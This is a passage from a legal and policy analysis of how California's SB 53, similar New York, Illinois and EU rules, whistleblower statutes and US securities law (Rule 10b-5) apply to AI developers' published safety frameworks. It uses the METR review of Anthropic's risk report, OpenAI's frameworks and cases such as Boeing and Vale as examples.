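The accusation is stronger for loss of control because the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent category, which left readers without a substitute rating. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", which gives it some room to change them. But it also wrote, without qualification, that it currently estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from loss of control. Large developers must also include their risk assessments in their transparency reports, so if OpenAI assessed loss of control and left the assessment out, that could be a violation whatever the framework promised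 about tiers.

### When a risk report is too reassuring

A developer can also publish something too reassuring without clearly breaking any promise. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. That part covered the danger that AI could speed up AI research so much that risks grow faster than people can manage. METR had seen a private version of the report and a good deal of other internal data.

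Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for AI speeding up AI development. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, describes its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The first is that Anthropic observes or expects its models to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that AI is a plausible cause of the increase. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated version of this threshold among the changes since the previous report, so the August report should be judged by the updated version.

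Anthropic expressed different levels of certainty in the public and private versions of its report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the public version, it wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

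In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In its summary, METR does not accuse Anthropic of breaking the law or Anthropic's own policy.

An employee might have been able to report the August wording as a violation of SB 53, but the case isn't obvious. Anthropic has a separate framework for the law, so a misstatement about a threshold in its voluntary policy is not automatically a misstatement about compliance with the legal framework. The employee would have to argue that the wording misled readers about catastrophic risk or how Anthropic manages it. The wording helps explain why the risk was low, which would support that argument.

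The next difficulty is deciding whether the understatement was material. The difference between 1.97 and 2 would hardly change anyone's view of the danger. An official might care more that Anthropic privately thought it could already be past its own warning level, while its public wording suggested that it was not. Anthropic evidently considered the threshold important enough to tell investors about. Cotra notes that it wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on November 10 it amended the filing to say that it had. But METR saw the private evidence and still agreed that the risk was low. If that conclusion was sound, the understatement probably wasn't material to the risk itself, though it may have been material to how soon officials thought they needed to act.

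The evidence on whether Anthropic acted in good faith is mixed. It gave METR the more doubtful private version, which a company trying to hide its doubts would be unlikely to do. Its best estimate was also below two, so the public sentence matched what it thought most likely. But the private version shows that the company knew its doubts were greater than readers could tell. Anthropic should also have been careful because in May, METR (2026) had found that the same section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

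Whether the wording was reasonable depends on what Anthropic knew in August. METR's later work shows that the speed-up is hard to measure. Most of its team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic can fairly argue that nobody could have given a reliable figure in August. But the same uncertainty counts against a flat "not yet", because Anthropic could have added the short clause "but it is plausible that we have" without disclosing any secrets.

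This looks like a weak case under SB 53, weaker than either complaint against OpenAI. It would be stronger if an employee had evidence that someone removed the doubt from the public version to avoid attention. Only insiders could easily find such evidence. According to METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa.

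### Whether enforcement makes developers promise less

These disputes suggest that a company's lawyers should advise it to promise less. Developers write their own frameworks, and SB 53 can penalise them for breaking those frameworks but not for writing weak ones. A strict promise therefore creates a legal risk that a vague one does not, and it may also slow the company down while its competitors carry on. On this argument, a developer that wants to avoid trouble will make its legally binding promises as loose as it can.

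Gallagher's main example is Anthropic, which published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 just before the law took effect, instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the new document as significantly thinner, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations. The Midas Project campaigns on this issue, so it is not neutral.

OpenAI's two documents allow a more direct comparison.

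| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident |
| Risks with defined levels | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
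| Response to a model that can automate cyberattacks | Security controls, safeguards against misuse, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | "appropriate safety mitigations" that bring the risk to an acceptable level |

The legal document covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk, but it commits OpenAI to less in response. It has no equivalent of the clause at issue in February. That fits the argument, as does the document's release three months after the first accusation.

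The usual reply is that SB 53 limits how far a developer can weaken its framework. The framework has to address all ten required subjects, and a developer that weakens it has to publish the new version and explain why. OpenAI's new document shows that the required subjects have some effect. Its definition of loss of control closely follows part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, including the list of crimes from murder to theft. The law very probably prompted that definition. Without the law, OpenAI might not have written any loss-of-control tiers, which the Midas Project has complained about.

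But a developer can address a subject without promising anything definite about it, and explaining a weaker promise does not make it stronger. Gallagher also reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball sees the law's flexibility as arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to set the best standards. Ball may be right about technical standards, but the law could stay flexible without phrases like "where appropriate and practicable". Lawmakers could let each developer choose its own test and still require it to name the test.

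Some of the weakening of safety commitments came before California could penalise developers for breaking them. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, more than five months before SB 53 became law. It removed AI persuasion from the risks the framework covers and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a category for further research. It also gave itself permission, under conditions, to reduce safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones. The same revision did make AI self-improvement a tracked risk. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) analysed that version and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

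Competition explains Anthropic's best-known retreat better than the law does. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said it couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old version had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic already had a separate document for SB 53 by then, so fear of the law gave it little reason to weaken the voluntary one. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that commercial pressure would lead companies to discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

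The law's clearest effect is that OpenAI and Anthropic now keep two sets of promises, one voluntary and one legally binding. It is less certain whether they made the binding documents vague to avoid penalties. The wording is what one would expect if they had, but it could also reflect uncertain science or the need to satisfy several laws at once. Avoiding such small fines would also be a weak motive for companies of this size.

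SB 53 still partly covers a promise that a company moves into a voluntary document. If OpenAI claimed to have put in place a safeguard from its Preparedness Framework but had skipped it, an employee could report the false claim.

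## Similar laws in New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have copied most of California's SB 53, so by 2028 a large developer that breaks its published safety framework could violate the law in three states at once. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force. New York's law is the RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois's law is the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Both use California's definition of catastrophic risk and its $500 million revenue test.

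| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow one's own framework | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
| Ban on materially false or misleading statements | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
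| Who can sue for it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Employee protection in the same law | Some safety staff | None | Some safety staff, and any employee through an amendment to another law |

### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and its amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act closer to California's law. It also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

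California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. New York's wording is close to the standard that California's lawmakers removed before their final vote. A developer that publishes one framework for the whole country will have to meet New York's stricter standard, so employees in every state could have clearer promises to cite. The New York act doesn't define "in detail", but a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act.

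New York's ban on false statements has the same wording as California's, including the good-faith exemption. But the act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. If the developer in the earlier example lets only its San Francisco staff use the untested model, skipping the test may not violate New York law. It probably would if staff in a New York office used the model too.

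The act contains no protection for employees. METR (2026) lists whistleblower protections among the features of the California, New York, Illinois and EU rules taken together, so a New York employee could wrongly conclude that the act includes them. An earlier version of the bill forbade retaliation, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025). Employees now have to rely on the state's general whistleblower statute.

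### What the hook adds to New York's Labor Law

That statute, section 740 of the Labor Law, is broader than California's. It forbids an employer to punish an employee for telling a supervisor or a public body about a practice that the employee reasonably believes either breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Before an amendment took effect in January 2022, the statute protected employees only if the practice both broke the law and created such a danger.

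Section 740 covers former employees and many individual contractors, whatever their job. It doesn't protect a report to a journalist. Before going to a public body, the employee must make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, except in cases such as an imminent and serious danger or a reasonable fear that a supervisor would destroy evidence.

New York employees therefore have less need than Californians to point to a violation of law. An employee with test results showing that a model gives real help with a biological weapon could report the danger even if the company had made no promises and published nothing.

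The skipped test is harder to report as a danger because there are no results. The employee would have to explain why this particular model is dangerous, perhaps by showing that the previous version almost reached the company's own threshold. A general worry that powerful AI might help terrorists probably isn't specific enough. From January 1, 2027, the employee can instead report that the company broke its framework or falsely claimed to have followed it. The Attorney General can also sue over either violation, whereas a danger alone does not violate the RAISE Act.

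Until then, an employee in New York could try to rely on SB 53. Section 740 defines a law to include any "state" statute, without expressly limiting this to New York's. A court might accept a breach of Californian law on that basis, but the argument is too uncertain for an employee to risk their job on it.

### Illinois's staggered start and outside audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to have a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The statute sets no later date for its ban on false statements.

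During 2027, then, skipping a promised test doesn't itself violate the Illinois law, but falsely claiming to have run it does. The ban on false claims about a developer's framework probably covers its Californian one, even if it has no Illinois one yet, because the law defines a framework by its content. The separate ban on misstating how the developer manages catastrophic risk would cover the claim anyway.

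From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor, who can see unredacted documents, checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties and describes any material deviations. An auditor who asked for the missing biological test could discover the breach without a tip from staff. After the audit, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. California's lawmakers dropped a similar requirement from SB 53, and New York's dropped one from the RAISE Act after heavy industry lobbying, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

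The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to federal securities law because it requires disclosure and leaves the public to judge the models. The comparison fits the ban on misleading statements but understates the change in 2028, when disclosing a broken promise will no longer be enough to comply. John Bailey also emphasizes disclosure in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

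Illinois protects employees in two ways. One is SB 315 itself, which protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, the state's emergency management agency, a federal authority, their own managers or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The act doesn't list the outside auditor among these recipients. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report.

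Everyone else can use the state's Whistleblower Act. Like New York's statute, it already protects employees who report what they believe in good faith to be a violation or a substantial and specific danger. SB 315 adds a clause that protects any employee who discloses "in good faith any violation" of the new AI law. The clause doesn't name a recipient, so it might cover disclosures to the auditor or even a journalist. But it doesn't explicitly protect an employee who mistakenly believes there was a violation, so a court could require an actual one. Reporting to the Attorney General is safer because the older provisions clearly cover it.

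SB 315 also has a drafting mistake that could worry a cautious employee. It exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, but refers to reports made under section 30, which has nothing to do with them. The employee protections are in section 20. A court would probably read the exemption as lawmakers meant it.

Large developers in Illinois must also share internal complaints and their responses with officers and directors every quarter, but not with anyone a complaint accuses. Connecticut recently passed a related requirement, SB 5. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes it as requiring quarterly summaries of anonymised internal reports about catastrophic risk. These records, like an employee's email to an executive, could make the good-faith exemption harder to use.

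### The European Union's separate duties and voluntary code

In the European Union, a developer's main duties come from the AI Act, not from the developer's own framework. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue.

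The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that sign that chapter agree to write and implement a safety framework and to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. Much of this material stays confidential, so outsiders are even less likely than in California to notice a breach.

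The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Under the act's timetable, the Commission gained its main enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

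The Code is voluntary, so departing from it does not in itself breach the AI Act. But a company that signed the Code normally relies on it to show that it complies with the Act. If it abandons part of the Code, it needs to show compliance another way.

| Situation | Evidence of a breach of the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| A company that never signed uses a different safety process. | No, if it can show that its process meets the act's duties. |
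| A signatory replaces a test with an equally good one and documents it. | Probably not. |
| A signatory skips the biological-weapons test for a model it is about to release and does nothing instead. | Yes, and strong evidence, because the act itself requires evaluation. |
| A signatory sends the AI Office an updated framework a few days late. | Very little, because that deadline comes from the Code. |

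An employee should therefore name the duty in the AI Act and use the Code as evidence of what meeting that duty normally involves. A report that mentions only the Code has the same problem as one based only on a voluntary promise in the United States.

The example of the model that only staff use is less certain under the AI Act, because the Act mainly covers models that a company places on the EU market and excludes some purely internal uses. But if the developer intended to release the model later, the duties would start during training under the Commission's guidelines, so skipping the test could already be a breach.

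The AI Act also has no general ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk. The Commission can fine a company for giving it misleading information in response to a formal request, but a false claim in a blog post could be punished only under another law, such as consumer-protection law. However, the Code covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. An employee in Europe may therefore be able to report a manipulation risk that falls outside California's definition of catastrophic risk.

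Since August 2, 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. They can report to an authority without telling their employer first. They can also go public if the authority takes no appropriate action, normally within three months, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. If the employer then punishes them, it has to prove that it did so for another reason.

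A directive takes effect through national law, so a researcher in Paris or Dublin can use these protections in a local court. A colleague dismissed in San Francisco probably can't, even if both reported the same breach to the AI Office.

### What could displace the state laws

Congress could preempt, or override, the state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Congress has enacted neither draft.

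Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state AI laws to survive the midterms but think a federal standard is possible.

The president has fewer options, because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. In December 2025, Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal funding. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were passing more AI laws six months later. Illinois enacted SB 315 the following month.

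Lawsuits against the frontier laws could still succeed. The main test so far has been Colorado's SB 24-205, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. It is an imperfect guide because, as Akerman describes it, the Colorado law tries to tell developers what their models should say or do, which the frontier laws don't. A closer comparison is xAI's challenge to a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data. Pao and colleagues report that a federal judge refused to block that law in March 2026 and that xAI has appealed. If the appeal court decided that the state can't compel such disclosures, developers would have a stronger argument against having to publish safety frameworks. Without published frameworks, the duty to comply might have no promises to enforce.

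Losing these laws would probably hurt employees in California most, because they would be protected only if they had another violation to report. New York and Illinois would still protect reports of danger under their general whistleblower statutes, unless Congress overrode those too.

A federal law could provide that violation, because breaking a federal duty of care would count as one under the general whistleblower statutes of all three states. An employee might not need to find a broken promise or a false statement, since under the Senate's version, releasing a dangerous model without reasonable precautions could itself be illegal.

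## Misleading investors about safety as securities fraud

Federal securities law doesn't depend on SB 53, so it would still apply if Congress overrode every state AI law. It prohibits developers from misleading investors, but doesn't require them to test their models or follow their safety frameworks.

### What Rule 10b-5 requires

The main prohibition is Rule 10b-5, adopted in 1942 by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates investment markets. It applies to the purchase or sale of any security, such as a share or a bond. Its most relevant part forbids making untrue statements of material fact, or leaving out a material fact if the omission makes what is said misleading.

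Investors and the SEC can both sue under the rule, but investors have more to prove.

| Element | Must an investor prove it? | Must the SEC prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A material statement that was false, or misleading because of an omission | Yes | Yes |
| Scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or recklessness | Yes | Yes |
| A connection with the purchase or sale of a security | Yes | Yes |
| Reliance on the statement | Yes | No |
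| Economic loss | Yes | No |
| Loss causation, meaning that the misstatement caused the loss | Yes | No |

The SEC can act before anyone loses money. It can also use section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, parts of which cover merely negligent misstatements in the offer or sale of securities. Courts generally don't let investors sue under that section.

A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court told courts to weigh the probability of an uncertain event against its magnitude. An unlikely disaster can therefore be material, since a 1% chance of a $20 billion liability is an expected loss of $200 million.

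But only the magnitude for the company counts. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so an accident that bankrupts the developer costs them about the same whether it kills a hundred people or a million.

### Developers that have not listed their shares

Rule 10b-5 covers "any security", including shares that a company sells privately. In 2018, for example, the SEC charged Theranos, a blood-testing company that never listed on a stock exchange, and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, with raising more than $700 million from investors through false claims about its technology.

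OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore subject to the rule while they were still private. According to PitchBook (2026), Anthropic had already raised $126.8 billion when it announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for a public offering (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI filed a week later. Whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employee agreements as early as 2024.

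A stock market listing makes it easier for investors to sue. Private investors have to show that they relied on the false statement, but on an efficient public market, courts presume that the share price reflects what the company has told the public, so anyone who buys at that price has indirectly relied on it. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had raised $75 billion in June.

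### Vague assurances and codes of conduct

Courts often dismiss claims about corporate virtue as puffery, meaning statements too vague or promotional to count as facts. The leading case in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, involved Hewlett-Packard, which had promoted its standards of business conduct to investors. In 2010 its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after an inquiry found that he had broken those standards, and the share price fell.

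In 2017, the court ruled against the investors, holding that a code of conduct is inherently aspirational because it describes how a company wants its people to behave and doesn't guarantee that they all do. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's statement that it is "committed to building AI responsibly" would almost certainly be puffery.

Safety frameworks are harder to classify because they mix aspirations with specific procedures. A company's promise to test every model is fraudulent only if the company never meant to keep it, while a claim that it has already tested every model is a statement of fact that can be disproved with records.

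Technical terms can make a statement easier to challenge. Investors sued General Motors and its driverless-car company, Cruise, after a Cruise car struck a pedestrian in October 2023 and dragged her about 20 feet. Executives had called the cars "fully driverless" and capable of "Level 4 autonomy". In March 2025 a federal judge in Michigan dismissed the claims about "fully driverless" but let some of the claims about "Level 4 autonomy" continue.

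Cooley lawyers explain this ruling in two slightly different ways. Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026), in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, attribute it to the judge's difficulty in deciding at such an early stage whether the cars met the technical criteria. In their later article on state AI laws, Pao and colleagues emphasise that an engineering standard defines Level 4, so the court could measure the statement against it. Both explanations could help someone challenging a claim that a model is below OpenAI's "High" threshold, since that term also has a published definition, although OpenAI wrote the definition and can change it.

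Lawyers at the law firm Cooley advise companies to prefer plain, nontechnical language in public statements because it is harder to test against a definition. SB 53 also gives companies an incentive to be vague.

### Opinions that leave out their basis

Developers often present safety judgments as opinions, such as "we believe the risk is low". The leading case on opinions is *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks.

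The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if a reasonable investor would make assumptions about how the company formed it, and the company leaves out facts that conflict with those assumptions. For instance, investors would expect a company to consult lawyers before giving an opinion about legal compliance. The case was about a registration statement, the document a company files to sell securities to the public, but the Ninth Circuit has applied the same approach to Rule 10b-5 since 2017.

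If a developer says it believes a model poses little biological risk, investors would assume that somebody has assessed that risk. The statement could mislead if nobody has, or if the company's own safety team concluded the opposite. One employee's dissent probably wouldn't make the statement misleading. In *Omnicare*, the Court said, for example, that a company need not disclose a junior lawyer's doubts if six more senior colleagues did not share them.

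Phrasing claims as opinions remains a strong defence. In August 2025 a California federal judge dismissed a case against the software company GitLab over its claims about AI, partly because the company had repeatedly written "we believe", "we think" and "we feel". Three former employees had alleged that the product fell short, but as Pao, Waxman and Piroli note, they didn't identify any feature that underperformed. A safety complaint from an employee is much more useful if it is specific, such as "the biology test for this model is missing" rather than "testing here is poor".

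### Silence and half-truths

A company doesn't commit fraud just by failing to disclose bad news. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors sued a company whose subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil. The company had not discussed the risk to its business from an upcoming international rule restricting the fuel's use in shipping. Its share price fell by about 41% in February 2018 after it announced a drop in storage contracts.

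The Supreme Court unanimously held that a "pure omission" doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers statements. A half-truth, meaning a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out, still does. In the Court's analogy, a child who ate a whole cake makes a pure omission by saying nothing about it, and tells a half-truth by admitting only to having had dessert.

This makes securities law much narrower than SB 53, which a large developer breaks simply by silently skipping a promised test. Under Rule 10b-5, an employee also has to identify something the company said. A published claim that "nine of our ten models passed biological testing" would probably be enough if the tenth had failed and the company had released it anyway, because many investors would assume the tenth was still awaiting its test.

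### Warning about a risk that has already happened

The risk warnings that companies routinely give investors can themselves be misleading. In March 2018 Google discovered a software bug that had exposed private data from its social network, Google+, for about three years. Google's legal staff warned executives that disclosing the bug would attract regulators' attention. The next month its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its previously described risks had not materially changed.

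In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue Alphabet, holding that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as something that might happen when it already has. The court treated Alphabet's more general statements about privacy as puffery, meaning they were too vague to support a fraud claim. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of Facebook in 2023. Facebook had warned that others might misuse its users' data, although it allegedly knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. The court held that the warning could be misleading even if the misuse had not yet damaged Facebook's business. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. Facebook had separately paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 to settle charges over the same warnings.

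These rulings are unusually helpful to AI employees in California. If a developer warns that its models "could" break into other companies' computers when staff know that one already has, an employee only needs to show that the company described a past event as a future possibility, not that it promised anything. The event still has to be important enough to affect investors, so a brief intrusion that did no damage might not count.

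### Showing what the company knew

Many of the remaining cases fail because investors can't adequately allege scienter. Since 1995, their complaints have had to set out specific facts that support a strong inference of scienter. In *Tellabs* (2007), the Supreme Court held that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. Investors usually have to meet this standard before they can demand the company's internal documents, so information from employees can be decisive. This pleading requirement doesn't apply to the SEC.

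For AI companies, the closest recent appellate ruling is about Tesla's driver-assistance technology. On December 2, 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by investors who said that Tesla and Elon Musk had misrepresented the technology's safety, abilities and timetable between 2019 and 2023. Musk had said that people drove more safely with the technology's help, which is different from saying that it drove more safely than people. According to Pao, Waxman and Piroli, the court also thought that Tesla's warnings about complex, changing technology weakened the inference that fraud explained its missed deadlines.

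That reasoning helps any AI developer that admits how uncertain its science is. It explains a wrong forecast much better than it does a false claim to have run a test, because whether the developer ran a test isn't a difficult scientific question.

The Cruise case shows how investors can overcome the problem. Cruise had publicly suggested that its car stopped on impact, but it had to report what really happened to regulators. The court compared the two accounts and found enough to support claims of both falsity and scienter. SB 53's confidential reports to California's Office of Emergency Services could allow a similar comparison. So could the internal reports that Connecticut will require. Pao and colleagues warn that investors could use them to show that a company knew its public description of AI risk was false.

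### The Vale and Boeing cases

The SEC has pursued two companies for statements about physical safety, though neither case was about AI. In January 2019 a dam collapsed at an iron mine in Brumadinho, Brazil, and killed 270 people. The dam belonged to Vale, a large mining company whose shares also traded in New York. The SEC sued Vale in April 2022, alleging that it had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates since 2016, while assuring investors in its sustainability reports that its dams followed the strictest international practices.

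The SEC said Vale's market value fell by more than $4 billion. In March 2023 Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million, consisting of a $25 million penalty and $30.9 million in returned gains and interest. It did not admit or deny the allegations.

The case resembles the skipped biological-weapons test because the company claimed to have met a safety standard and its own records allegedly showed that it had not. The sustainability reports are also a useful comparison because companies write them for the general public as well as investors, much as AI developers do with safety frameworks and system cards.

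The Boeing case concerned the company's safety assurances after two crashes of its 737 MAX. The first crash, in Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people. A month later Boeing said the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown. According to the SEC, an internal review had already found that the flight-control software, MCAS, posed a continuing safety issue, and Boeing had begun to redesign it. The second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people. Boeing and its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, then told the public that the software's certification process had no gaps, despite information to the contrary.

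In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, again without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Boeing's payment was 200 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. The SEC found only negligence under section 17(a), so it did not have to show that anyone meant to deceive.

Neither settlement binds a court deciding an AI case under Rule 10b-5. In both cases, the SEC acted only after hundreds of deaths had exposed the danger. The law does not require the SEC to wait for a disaster, but it may be hard to interest a busy agency in a missing test that has not hurt anyone. The SEC has also disbanded the environmental and social task force that contributed to the Vale case.

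### How AI-washing differs

Most AI-related securities disputes so far have been about "AI-washing", or claiming AI abilities that a company doesn't have. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025 federal authorities charged the founder of Nate, a private shopping-app company that had raised more than $42 million. Nate told investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere allegedly did so by hand.

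Investors filed 16 AI-related class actions in 2025, up from 15 in 2024 and seven in 2023, according to Cornerstone Research figures that Pao and colleagues cite. The SEC now has a cyber and emerging technologies unit that checks whether companies describe their AI accurately.

The same law applies to misleading statements about safety, but the effect on investors can be quite different. Nate's investors paid for technology that hardly existed, while an investor in a frontier developer may own shares in a company whose model works extremely well, and the concealed ability may be part of what makes the model valuable. If the truth came out, the share price might not fall at all, which would defeat most claims for damages but wouldn't stop the SEC from bringing a case.

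### Applying the rule to the skipped test

Suppose the developer in the earlier example skips the biological-weapons test and publishes a report saying it followed its framework. It then sells $5 billion of new shares to private investors, giving them the report along with its accounts.

The statement is false, and because it is about the past, the developer can't easily defend it as an aspiration or an opinion. The connection with a sale is also clear because the developer gave the report to the buyers. That connection would be easier to dispute if the report had appeared only on the developer's website, but courts interpret this requirement broadly, and a company raising money knows that investors read what it publishes.

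Materiality is less certain. If the model is a research prototype that the developer will never sell, a missing test may have little effect on the company's value. The missing test matters much more if the model is about to become the main product and a bad result would delay the launch by six months. A possible fine under SB 53 adds little to materiality, since $1 million is trivial to a company selling $5 billion in shares. Losing an important customer that required the test could be material.

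Officials and investors don't always have the same concerns, so a false statement might violate SB 53 but not Rule 10b-5, or the reverse. For example, a false claim about a model's tendency to give biased hiring advice falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but it could be material to investors if the hiring product earns much of the company's revenue.

Scienter depends on what the people responsible for the statement knew. An executive who sincerely relied on a signed checklist probably lacked scienter, but one who received an employee's emailed warning and still repeated the claim to investors without checking looks reckless. The email also gives the SEC or an investor a dated record of what the executive knew.

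A developer that published nothing after skipping the test might still have an old web page that reads "we test every model before our staff use it". That sentence describes current practice, so it became false when staff began using the untested model. If the developer showed the page to investors after that, it would be making a false statement to them.

### What Anthropic told investors about its threshold

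Anthropic's S-1, the form on which a company registers shares for their first sale to the public, contains a statement about a voluntary safety policy. In the original version, filed on October 26, 2026, the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the passage on AI-accelerated research changed twice in the following two weeks. In October, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. That was a sensible correction under the Alphabet and Facebook rulings, because the company stopped presenting a past event as only a possibility. In the same version, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in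 its Responsible Scaling Policy.

On November 10, Anthropic told investors in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had determined it met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because an expected doubling is enough.

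There is no evidence that the statement was misleading, but other facts could have made it so.

| Hypothetical fact | Why the statement would have misled investors |
|---|---|
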